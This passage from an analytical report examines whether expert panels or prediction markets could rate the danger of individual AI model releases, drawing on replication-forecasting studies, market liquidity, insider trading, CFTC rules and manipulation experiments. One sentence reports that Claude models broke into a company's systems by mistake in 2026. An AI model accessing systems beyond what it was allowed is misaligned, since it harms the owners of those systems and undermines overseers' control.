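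Someone also has to select the experts. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that a manager who trusts their staff would gain from using an elite crowd. He would still let almost anyone trade in a market that serves as a public institution, because whoever certifies the elite may be pressured to favour insiders. The same concern applies to AI ratings if the developer chooses the panel.

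An organiser may be able to use both methods together. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with people's own stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone. The traders evidently had information that the prices did not reflect, and asking them to state a probability as well takes little extra effort.

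### Three thousand papers

Rating AI models means applying one question to many items of the same kind, whereas a tournament on world events mixes very different questions. The nearest parallel to rating models is SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. It studied how well people and machines can predict whether a published finding in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate, meaning that a new study with new data finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

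Two teams rated the same 3,000 papers. Replication Markets ran surveys with rewards for accuracy, followed by prediction markets. The repliCATS project used small groups that followed the IDEA protocol. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues checked both against 37 independent replications with large samples:

| | Median AUC (range) | Median share classified correctly (range) |
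|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

Both methods clearly did better than guessing, but neither was clearly more accurate than the other. The markets were right on 27 of the 37 papers (73%) and the panels on 25 (68%), a difference of only two papers. The 95% intervals are about 57% to 85% for the markets and 51% to 80% for the panels. The identical AUCs are also weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because each has a margin of error of roughly ±0.16 if about half of the papers replicated. If one method really were five points more accurate and the two disagreed on 15% of papers, it would take around 470 replications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

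The programme's public summary, Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives different success rates, 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. These are the results of each team's best-performing metric rather than the median. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the panels' data, lists 38 ways of combining the group members' answers, and whichever happens to fit 37 outcomes best will look better than it would on new papers. A company has to pick its method before it knows the outcomes, so the medians are a fairer guide to what it could expect. Either the summary or the paper also seems to have the two figures reversed, because the paper's table gives 78% as the top of the panels' range and 76% as the top of the markets' range.

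Both results were lower than the markets' organisers had hoped. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, wrote in *Predicting replicability* (2021) that 80–90% accuracy should be possible, partly because earlier markets had been one-off events that gave traders no feedback.

Errors in the verdicts may explain some of the shortfall. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined thirteen ways of judging whether a finding has replicated and concluded that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to decide. If a tenth of the verdicts were wrong at random, a rater who was actually right 80% of the time would score only 74%.

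### Do they beat a simple rule?

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled a larger sample of 103 findings from four earlier projects. Researchers first estimated in a survey the chance that each finding would replicate, then traded on whether it would. The market correctly predicted the outcome for 75 findings (73%), and the average survey answer did so for 68 (66%).

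Gordon and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.29), but they tested the two sets of predictions as if they concerned different findings. Their published counts imply that the two methods disagreed on only 11 findings, and that the market was right about 9 of them. If the methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence for the market. The market's average error was also smaller, at 0.384 against 0.423, and that difference was statistically significant. But most of it disappears if the survey is scored by the share of people who thought a finding would replicate, instead of by their average probability, which lowers the survey's error to 0.39. As in the tournament, the rule for combining answers mattered about as much as the choice between a survey and a market.

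The original paper's *p*-value, a standard measure of how surprising its result would be if there were no effect, predicted replication about as well as either. Findings with a *p*-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28% of the time. Using that cut-off alone would have given the right answer for about 73% of the findings, the same as the market, at almost no cost. However, the market's prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes, at 0.58 compared with 0.46 for the *p*-value rule.

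One part of SCORE directly compared a structured panel, a market and a simple rule. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) covers 100 claims from papers that had not yet passed peer review, 29 of which were tested in replications with a large enough sample. After discussion, groups of experienced researchers classified 64% of those 29 correctly, and groups of undergraduates 66%. The final market price was right 69% of the time, but the opening price, which was based on the *p*-value, was right 76% of the time. On average, about two weeks of trading by informed people made the price less accurate, although the gap is again only two papers. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, someone who predicted success every time would have scored 66%. The researchers called both methods' performance "below expectations and below what would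 be desirable in practice".

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, reached a similar result. It covered replications of well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly. Prices correlated somewhat more strongly with the outcomes than survey answers did (0.43 against 0.26), but the intervals around both correlations are very wide.

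| Test | Outcomes | Market | Panel or survey | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 73% | 66% (survey) | 73% (*p*-value) |
| SCORE, main comparison | 37 | 73% | 68% (panel) | not reported |
| SCORE, COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 69% | 64–66% (panels) | 76% (*p*-value) |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 64% | 64% (survey) | 57% (always predict success) |

Markets do as well or slightly better in every row, and the rows together are stronger evidence than any one alone. However, in the first and last rows the same people answered the survey and then traded. They had more time to think before trading, and people who expect to trade may also answer a survey more carefully. Chandrashekar and colleagues recommend randomising the order to test whether it affects the results, and doubt that the small gain in accuracy is worth the extra cost of a market.

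Surveys and markets were also both too optimistic. In the pooled data, forecasters expected 61% to 63% of findings to replicate, but 49% did. Market forecasts were right for 28 of the 31 findings predicted to fail but only 47 of the 72 predicted to replicate. A shared bias like this is worrying for danger ratings because a company that asked both a panel and a market might take their agreement as confirmation.

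For AI ratings, the equivalent of the *p*-value rule would be a formula that uses only a model's benchmark results and safeguards. Anyone proposing a panel or a market should probably first show that it does better than such a formula.

### Machine raters

SCORE also tested whether software could assess findings. Three teams built systems to predict the human experts' assessments, including an artificial market in which the traders were programs. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, the systems matched the spread of human judgements fairly well but could not tell findings that replicated from those that didn't. This is a reason to check language models against outcomes, and not only against human panellists' answers, before replacing a panel with them.

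Later systems have done better. In 2025, the Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a public competition and gave entrants results from past replications to learn from. Its *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results* reports that none of the 10 teams in the first round beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, but all 15 teams in the second round did. Of the claims that their best models rated in the top fifth for likelihood of replicating, 78% replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

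The third round moved to studies of health behaviour, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. Their models still ranked claims reasonably well, as 61% of the top fifth replicated and 29% of the bottom fifth did, but the probabilities were too high. The replication rate had fallen to 46%, from 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds, and the models may have been fitted to the earlier rates. With only 41 claims in the round, some of the decline could be luck. Still, a drop of less than ten points in the base rate may have been enough to spoil many systems' calibration. Ratings of AI models could have the same problem, because nobody knows the base rate of serious harm from them to within a factor of ten.

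### From papers to AI models

About half of the papers in these projects failed to replicate. At that rate, if a rater correctly classifies 73% of the bad items and 73% of the good ones, 73% of the items they flag are in fact bad. Serious harms from a single AI model are rare, so the same accuracy would produce mostly false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, 5 of which lead to serious harm, the rater would flag about 272, of which about 4 would be dangerous. The flags would still be informative, because a flagged deployment would have a 1.3% chance of causing serious harm and an unflagged one 0.2%. But a company that acted on them would hold back about 268 harmless releases to stop about 4 harmful ones.

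The experiments also give no evidence about very low probabilities. In the 28 markets that Chandrashekar and colleagues ran, final prices ranged from 35% to 95%. A risk threshold is more likely to be at 2% or 0.1%. At probabilities that low, the cost of tying up money distorts market prices, and panellists' estimates differ a hundredfold. A method may be unable to distinguish 0.1% from 1% even if it can distinguish 40% from 80%.

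Forecasts about replications are also easier to check than forecasts about harms such as a billion-dollar cyberattack, because a sponsor can order a replication. The protocol and the definition of success are fixed in advance, and the result arrives within a few years at most. Even so, the main comparison of SCORE's two methods, published seven years after the programme began, had outcomes for only 37 of 3,000 papers. Replications are much more like evaluation contracts, which pay out on the result of a specified test. The replication studies suggest that a market or a panel could give a company a useful but quite fallible forecast of whether an outside institute would find that its model can take over a simulated network.

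Such a test must still be informative about real-world harm, and some evidence suggests that forecasters find that kind of link harder to predict. The study of COVID-19 preprints cites an earlier project in which surveys and markets predicted the results of 22 tests of whether established theories would hold in a new setting. Both were right only 50% of the time.

Finally, everyone in the replication studies could read the evidence. Chandrashekar and colleagues gave their forecasters the original articles, the plans for the new studies and a short summary of each. That may be why surveys and markets agreed closely, with correlations above 0.8. Before an AI model is released, its developer holds most of the evidence about it. A panel can see that evidence under a confidentiality agreement, but the public can't trade on it.

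Access to a company's private tests seems to favour panels, though less decisively than one might expect. Atanasov and colleagues note that elite forecasters in the IARPA tournament, using public information, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified material. But those forecasters could follow world events in the news, while outsiders may know very little about a model that nobody outside the company has used. None of the studies in this section compared a panel that had seen the company's tests with a market that hadn't.

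## Would enough informed people trade on one model?

In the replication markets, recruited researchers received the relevant documents and traded on outcomes that were close to a coin toss. A market on one AI model's danger would have neither advantage. It would probably be a *thin market*, one with so few traders or so little money that its price carries little information and moves easily.

Prediction markets attract plenty of money overall. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures exchanges and prediction markets. Its proposed rule from June, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), put 2025 trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion. But only $40 changed hands in a day on one Polymarket contract about Fable 5's return, even though the contract had a near deadline and a good deal of press coverage. Traders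 on a contract about harm would wait longer for a payout, and they would be correcting a much smaller probability.

The traders would also have to divide their attention among many contracts. If companies release 50 notable deployments a year and a sponsor lists three kinds of harm for each, the few people who understand both AI and, say, computer security would be spread across 150 contracts. Models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 within six months of Fable 5, so for much of its term, a twelve-month contract on Fable 5 would cover a deployment that fewer and fewer people used.

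A sponsor can pay for more attention. In the earlier example, a market maker needed a *b* of about $760,000 to offer a researcher $10,000 for discovering that a risk was 3% rather than 1%. Doing this for 50 deployments would cost the sponsor an average of at most about $2.1 million a year if the starting price of 1% was right, which is close to the cost of the single laboratory trial of beginners. However, the sponsor would need to be able to pay $175 million if every model caused the harm, and several of these losses could well come at once, since one flaw may affect several models.

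### How few traders are enough?

Small markets have worked inside companies. In *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002), Chen and Plott describe markets at Hewlett-Packard in which small groups of employees predicted sales. The market forecasts were closer to actual sales than the official forecasts in six of eight cases. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that market forecasts at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company had up to 25% less squared error than forecasts by the companies' own experts. Ford and the unnamed company used a subsidised market maker.

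These employees worked with the relevant facts every day and soon learned whether they were right. Healy, Linardi and colleagues (2010) tested a harder case in *Prediction Markets: Alternative Mechanisms for Complex Environments with Few Traders*. They gave groups of three people in a laboratory separate pieces of evidence and compared an ordinary market with other methods, including a market maker and a repeated poll much like Delphi. When the evidence was complex, the poll did better than the ordinary market. The danger of an AI model is surely a complex question, so this result favours a panel if only a handful of people are qualified to answer.

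More money in a market doesn't necessarily make its prices more accurate. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Paul Tetlock, 2008) examined short-term contracts on sport and finance, and found that prices were no closer to the outcomes when trading was easier, and were sometimes further away. A regulator that accepted a price only above some minimum volume would therefore be relying on a weak test. It matters more whether traders are informed and whether they gain by correcting errors.

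### The cost of betting against a disaster

For rare events, they often don't gain, because a seller has to tie up a deposit. That is why a risk of 0.1% could trade at 3.9 cents in the earlier example, where savings paid 4%. In general, if the true risk is *r* and money could safely earn interest at a rate *i* elsewhere, selling a one-year contract for *p* dollars, with a deposit of 1 − *p*, pays only if

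1 − *r* ≥ (1 − *p*)(1 + *i*), which means *p* ≥ 1 − (1 − *r*) / (1 + *i*)

A buyer also gives up interest, so in the same example a well-informed buyer would pay at most *r* / (1 + *i*), or 0.096 cents. Nobody who knows the true risk gains by trading at a price between 0.096 and 3.9 cents. The price can therefore stay at 0.5 or 3.5 cents for months, and people can learn little about the model from it.

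Shorter contracts don't help, because the risk shrinks along with the interest:

| Length of contract | True chance of the event | Lowest price at which selling pays |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.025% | 1.0 cents |
| One year | 0.1% | 3.9 cents |
| Five years | 0.5% | 18.2 cents |

The obvious remedy is for exchanges to pay interest on open positions, and some do. Kalshi, an American exchange, began paying about 4% a year in 2024. Polymarket followed in 2025 with a 4% "holding reward", but only on selected long-running contracts, mainly about politics. Both rates can change, and at such low probabilities it matters if they fall even slightly below the return on a safe investment. If the true risk is 0.1%, the exchange pays 3.5% and a safe investment pays 4%, the lowest worthwhile selling price is still 0.6 cents, six times the true risk. An exchange whose smallest price step is one cent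 couldn't display a risk of 0.1%.

A sponsor could also estimate the distortion by listing a second contract of the same length on a practically impossible event. If that contract trades at 3.8 cents and the AI contract at 4.8, the implied risk is about 1%. This works only if both markets have enough sellers to set the price, which is doubtful when trading is this thin.

### Contracts that nobody could collect on

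A contract that pays out on human extinction would lack buyers, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Even a trader who was sure that an AI model would kill everyone within a year would have no reason to buy one, so a price near zero would be compatible with any belief about the risk.

One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Caplan in effect made a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation that will not be repaid if the world ends. If he could safely earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, he would break even if the chance of doom over the thirteen years were 35%. But the terms of such a loan also depend on how much the borrower wants cash now and whether he will be able to repay, so the terms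 in a market for these loans would reflect ordinary credit risk as well as the risk of extinction.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at existing prices instead, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect a catastrophe. But rates should also rise if investors expect AI to make everyone rich, and they can't be used to measure the danger of a single model. Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, which would gain value as a disaster became more likely, though their price would reflect only disasters that a refuge could survive.

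For a single model, trading is more practical on smaller harms that the exchange and its customers would survive. Someone must then judge how the chance of a billion-dollar attack relates to the chance of extinction, because market prices can't determine that.

### The people who know most

The people best placed to correct a price on one model are its developer's staff, the outside testers who saw it before release, and officials at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Most of them have promised to keep what they know confidential.

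In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. Unusual Whales, which analyses trading data, then flagged 77 positions on OpenAI-related events as suspicious, based on signs such as account age and bet size. These signs don't prove that the traders were insiders. Most of the events were things like product launches and Sam Altman's job as chief executive, so even if insiders held all 77 positions, little of the information they traded on would have been about danger.

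American law allows some trading by people who know more than others. But the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits, among other things, misusing confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An engineer who trades on an unpublished test result probably breaks this rule. A researcher who finds the same weakness by testing the public version of the model owes no such duty, but can't start testing until the model is released, which is too late to inform the release decision.

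There is a good argument for letting insiders trade anyway. The price would reflect what they know even if their managers preferred not to hear it, and an anonymous trade is less risky for a worried engineer than a signed memo. The usual objection that insiders take money from other traders is also weaker if a sponsor funds the market maker, because the sponsor bears much of the loss and is already paying for information.

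Withheld warnings are a more serious problem. Suppose an engineer learns of a flaw that raises the chance of a serious incident from 1% to 30%. With *b* at $10,000, an engineer who moved the price to 30% would gain about $34,000 if the incident happened and lose about $3,500 if it didn't, for an expected profit of about $7,800. But if the engineer reports the flaw and the company repairs it, the incident becomes unlikely and the engineer probably loses the $3,500, so the engineer has a financial reason to stay silent when a warning would do the most good.

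A trader could instead buy first, publish the finding and sell once the price had risen, much as some short sellers bet against a company and then publish evidence of fraud. That rewards disclosure, but publishing a software weakness may also alert attackers before anyone has fixed it. Even without an announcement, outsiders would infer from a sudden jump in the price that someone had found something. If ordinary traders expect to lose to insiders, some will leave, and the market will become thinner.

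The case for insider trading looks weak for flaws that a company can still repair, because a trader could profit by leaving the danger in place. It looks better for questions where that isn't possible, such as whether a planned evaluation will find a given capability.

### What American law allows

Two new federal rules affect these contracts. The CFTC approved the first on 23 November 2026. The agency's announcement, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026), describes a separate reporting framework for certain "fully collateralized" contracts, in which traders deposit their maximum possible loss in advance. According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes event-contract reporting rule, ends no-action relief* (2026), exchanges will report these contracts as they report futures, instead of relying on exemptions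 that CFTC staff had granted since 2017. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) adds that the change begins on 29 January 2027 and that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities.

This should make it easier to catch an employee who trades on a secret test result, at least on a registered exchange. It may also remove some of the few people whose trades would make the price informative.

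The second rule, which the CFTC approved on 4 December, covers what people may bet on. It implements a statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, that lets the agency block a contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity that the agency adds by rule. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* reports that the rule bans no contracts automatically, but that the CFTC expects to reject the overwhelming majority of those that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so not before February 2027.

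Under the rule, a contract "involves" an activity if an event within that activity determines who gets paid. The CFTC explained this test with examples in its June proposal. A contract on whether a politically motivated cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than a day involves terrorism. A contract on whether a court convicts someone of fraud does not involve unlawful activity, because the court's judgment is a lawful act. Applied to possible contracts on Fable 5, this reasoning gives roughly the following results, although the agency has not ruled on any of them:

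| What the contract pays on | What determines payment | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model in a $1 billion cyberattack | A crime | Covered, and likely to fail |
| A political group uses it to shut down a power grid | Terrorism | Covered, and almost certain to fail |
| A mass computer outage from any cause | Possibly an attack | Covered unless the terms exclude terrorism and war |
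| An institute reports that the model took over a test network | A published test result | Probably not covered |
| A named panel states a probability of harm | A published judgement | Probably not covered |

The third row shows that neutral wording would not get round the rule. In the June proposal, the CFTC said it would treat a neutrally worded contract as involving terrorism, assassination or war if one of these could trigger payment and the terms didn't exclude it. A sponsor could list a contract on outages caused only by accidents, but that would leave out some of the most serious misuse. The CFTC proposed to be more lenient towards contracts on general crime rates over long periods. A contract on the yearly number of ransomware attacks might pass, but it would measure the risk from all causes, not the danger of one model.

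It is harder to say how the rule would treat a model that breaks into a company's systems by mistake, as Claude models did in 2026. A person who did the same might be committing a crime, but crimes usually require intent, and there may be no culprit if the break-in was an accident.

The CFTC's reasons for distrusting contracts on terrorism apply fairly well to AI. It argued that prices would not reflect the true probability, because the public can't see the secret evidence and those who can may not trade. It also wrote that an expert who uncovers an assassination plot should tell the authorities instead of betting on it. A tester who finds that a model helps people build weapons is in much the same position.

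The proposal counted safeguards that keep likely insiders out in a contract's favour, so an exchange can improve a contract's chances in review by adding them. A public market on AI danger would therefore be most acceptable to the regulator if it excluded the people who know most. The review can also take up a large part of a model's commercial life. According to EconoTimes, it must begin within 10 days of listing, the exchange receives the regulator's written concerns by day 15, and a final order may come as late as day 90. If no order comes by then, the contract may stay listed.

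### The market that Congress stopped

Public disgust can end a market quickly. In 2003 DARPA, the defence research agency that later funded the replication markets, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson had helped to design. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries, such as a country's level of unrest in a given quarter. The project's website also displayed sample contracts on an assassination and a missile attack. On 28 July two senators denounced the project as a scheme for betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

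The market never opened, so its accuracy was never tested. Hanson later argued, from a survey of the press coverage, that better-informed articles had been more favourable to it. Even if he is right, a sponsor of contracts on AI catastrophes should expect similar headlines. The market was cancelled in one day, and no one had to show that it would cause harm. Most of the planned contracts were about general conditions in a country, but people came to associate all of them with a few lurid examples. A sponsor who wants to protect evaluation contracts would be wise not to list contracts on mass deaths beside them.

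### A closed market

A company or a government institute could avoid much of this by running a private market among its own evaluators, selected staff and outside experts with clearance. Participants could discuss confidential test results freely, and the public would not see the price. If they traded in points and competed for prizes, nobody would have to tie up savings, so the 3.9-cent problem would disappear. Trading in points rather than money would also raise fewer legal questions.

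American intelligence staff with security clearances traded on world events in a classified prediction market for about a decade from 2010. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found the market more accurate than the forecasts in intelligence reports. However, the reports rarely gave numbers, so analysts had to estimate the intended probabilities from the text. Mandel (2019) replied that it was too soon to tell which was more accurate. The example at least shows that a secret market can attract enough traders, but the intelligence services have many more cleared staff than any AI developer has evaluators.

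Twenty contracts on the results of planned evaluations, each starting at 50% with *b* at $1,000, would cost the sponsor at most about $13,900. Split among thirty people, that is about $460 each, which is enough for a friendly competition but not to pay for weeks of research. The company would therefore need to give people working time to study the evidence, as it would for a panel.

Staff may also share a bias. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that Google's internal prediction markets overpriced outcomes that were good for the company. Employees whose shares would rise after a successful launch might similarly underrate the danger of a model they built. Including outside evaluators would help. Hiding traders' names from managers would also help, because an engineer who bets against a launch may worry about being denied a promotion.

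A market of thirty people who all read the same test reports would differ little from a panel that updates its estimates every day. The market's main advantage would be speed, since a tester could move the price the evening a worrying result came in, without waiting for the next round of questionnaires. But a company deciding how to restrict a model needs to know what the testers are worried about, and a price doesn't show that. The company would probably get more from a panel that gives reasons and votes in private, alongside a small market on upcoming evaluations.

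## Can a rating be manipulated?

A developer that wants to release a model gains from a low rating, and a competitor may gain from a high one. Either could try to change a market's price by trading, or a panel's estimate by influencing who sits on it and what its members see. Hanson, who devised the market maker described earlier, argues that attempts to manipulate a market tend to make its prices more accurate.

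### Why a manipulator might help

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds to a standard market model one trader who wants to make a profit but also wants the price to be close to a target. The penalty for missing the target grows with the square of the distance between the price and the target.

A manipulator's trades don't reflect evidence about the event, so on average the manipulator loses money to traders whose trades do. Those traders expect to win this money, so they have a reason to investigate the question and bet more. They know that a manipulator may be present but not what price the manipulator wants, so they treat any large trade as partly information and partly manipulation. They sometimes discount it too little and sometimes too much, but if they are right on average, these errors cancel out and the manipulator's average target has no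 effect on the price. More uncertainty about the target can improve the price's accuracy, because it makes informed trading more profitable.

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that a particular trade can move the price if nobody else reacts. He argues that manipulators make prices more accurate on average, across everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know. That should reassure a regulator who uses hundreds of prices, but it is less reassuring to one who has to decide about a single release.

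The argument also requires informed traders who can profit by betting against the manipulator. For an AI model, confidentiality keeps most of them out of the market, so correcting the price would depend on outsiders doing their own research.

Traders must also be willing to take the risk. An earlier version of the model, in Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders care only about their average profit. Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) calls this unrealistic. A reply on the same page points out that bets in thin markets are small compared with traders' wealth, so traders shouldn't worry much about risk. That seems right for a $200 bet but not for a $2 million one.

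### Experiments and election markets

Early laboratory experiments supported Hanson. In one he published with Oprea and David Porter in 2006, some traders earned extra money when the price was high. The others knew which way these traders wanted to push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, studied people who watch a market without trading, as a regulator would. Manipulators earned a bonus based on how many observers chose a particular answer. They tried to move the price, but this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

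In both experiments, the manipulators bore their own trading losses. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) tested manipulators who did not. Eight traders each received a private hint about which of two events would occur, and each hint had a two-thirds chance of being correct. Most rounds also included a manipulator, who knew the answer and held a third of the market's money. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much outside forecasters bet on the wrong event. The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints was 0.69 and 0.59 in two versions without manipulators, but 0.02 in the version with them, which made the price practically useless as a forecast.

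Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version, with 20 short rounds, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But a developer with a launch at stake would care as little about trading losses as the manipulators in the experiment did.

Real election markets have mostly recovered quickly from attacks. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes how one trader's sales on the exchange TradeSports cut the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes on 15 October 2004. The price returned to its old level in less than an hour. In New York's betting markets between 1880 and 1944, where party operatives openly placed bets, prices recovered within days. Rhode and Strumpf also made random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, and the effects typically faded in a few hours.

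However, the October 2004 attack used only about $20,000 and was covered in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. If the attacker wanted publicity, this was a cheap way to get it. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015), which examined every trade in a 2012 presidential market, warns that rich partisans might manipulate such markets. A loss that would ruin most traders is small next to a campaign's budget.

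Election markets have many traders, and anyone can compare the price with the polls. Smaller markets on more obscure questions are a better guide to what would happen in a market on an AI model's danger.

### Pushing 817 prices at random

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on Manifold, a play-money prediction market site. They randomly divided 817 markets, many of them about AI, into three groups. They placed one bet in each market in two of the groups, raising the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lowering it by 5 points in the other, and left the third group alone. Each bet cost at most 200 units of Manifold's currency, which users could turn into a $2 donation to charity.

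A bet of at most $2 could distort a public probability for two months. The gap between the raised and lowered prices was 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Some markets recovered faster than others. After a week, prices had reversed 33% of the change in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the others. The reversal was 47% where Metaculus had the same question and 23% elsewhere. Neither difference is quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but both fit Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which people who know little about an event treat the price as evidence, so a manipulator who moves the price also changes what they believe. This would be a problem for contracts on a single AI model's danger, which would have few traders and usually no outside estimate. The organiser could probably make them harder to manipulate by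 publishing a panel's estimate beside the price.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the effect was still visible after six days. The main experiment largely left out markets with prices near zero because those prices cost more to move. Most danger ratings would be in that range.

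A simulation shows how the effect depends on a manipulator's wealth. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, combined 100 well-informed traders with one rich trader who sticks to a wrong valuation. The rich trader needed about 40% of all the money to distort the price noticeably, and the distortion lasted longer when the others learned slowly or followed the price. Once the price settles, their approximate formula is

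error in the price = rich trader's share of the money × error in that trader's valuation

If the true risk is 3% and a developer with 40% of the money trades as if it were zero, the price settles at 1.8%, below a threshold of 2%. Holding 40% of the money would be very expensive in a presidential election market, but in a market where the other traders have $10,000 in total, the developer needs only about $6,700.

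It can also be hard to tell a manipulator from a trader with strong beliefs. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024 temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Trump then won the election.

### What it would cost for one model

Hahn and Tetlock (2006) note in *Information Markets* that manipulation may be more likely when traders have a large stake in the decision itself. A developer's stake in a model's release is far larger than the sums traded in a thin market.

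Suppose the true chance of a $1 billion attack involving Fable 5 and the market price are both 3%, but the developer wants the price below 1%. The market maker's *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price, is $10,000, as in the earlier example. To push the price down to 0.9%, the developer has to stake $12,040. It loses the stake if the attack happens and gains $214 if it doesn't.

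average result = 0.03 × (−$12,040) + 0.97 × $214 ≈ −$153

The push costs about $150 on average, though the developer makes a small profit 97% of the time. Pushing the price to 1.9%, just below a 2% threshold, would cost only $28 on average. If nobody else trades before the release decision, the developer can reverse its trade afterwards and get its whole stake back.

A trader who moves the price back up to 3% earns the same $153 on average. The trader risks only $214 but would lose it 97% of the time. Like the $132 in the earlier example, the reward is too small to pay for any research.

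If a new model adds $500 million a year to a developer's revenue, an invented but modest figure for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic, each day of delay costs about $1.4 million in revenue, roughly 9,000 times the average cost of pushing the price down. Even if another trader corrected the price every day for a month and the developer pushed it down again each time, the developer would lose only about $4,600 on average, although it would need stakes of about $361,000.

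A sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by raising *b*, since all these amounts are proportional to it. The last column assumes that the market opened at 1%.

| *b* | Developer's stake | Average cost of the push, and average reward for correcting it | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $12,040 | $153 | $46,000 |
| $760,000 | $915,000 | $11,700 | $3.5 million |
| $90 million | $108 million | $1.4 million | $414 million |

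To make pushing the price once cost as much as a day's delay, the sponsor would have to risk $414 million on a single contract. Anyone correcting the price would also have to bet $1.9 million on a 3% chance of winning, and few people would do that even at favourable odds.

Hanson's argument requires only that correcting the price be worth someone's time, not that manipulation be unaffordable. With *b* at $760,000, the $11,700 reward would pay for some research, and the developer would need another $915,000 each time it pushed the price again. But correction works only if outsiders can discover the true risk.

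A competitor that wanted to delay the release would need less money. If the true risk were 1% and *b* were $10,000, the competitor could raise the price to 3% by staking $204 and would lose $92 on average.

### Changing the outcome instead of the price

A trader can also influence the event that determines whether a contract pays. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched contracts that paid $1 if bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who held these contracts could try to move the price by buying or selling bitcoin just before the window closed.

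Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the launch, net buying or selling of bitcoin on the exchange Binance rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The price partly reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests the trades did not reflect real news. Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In those windows, outcomes that the market had given at least a 90% chance failed 34% of the time when the late trading went against them, compared with 1% in normal windows.

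Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as manipulators based on their profits, not on evidence of intent, so some of the owners may just have been lucky. These accounts made $8.2 million in two months, mostly at the expense of ordinary traders.

In August, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, which it soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. The accounts that met the same criteria made $7.4 million in manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Some decline was likely anyway, because Dai and colleagues had picked these accounts for their earlier profits. But the burst of late trading also largely disappeared, so the change probably worked.

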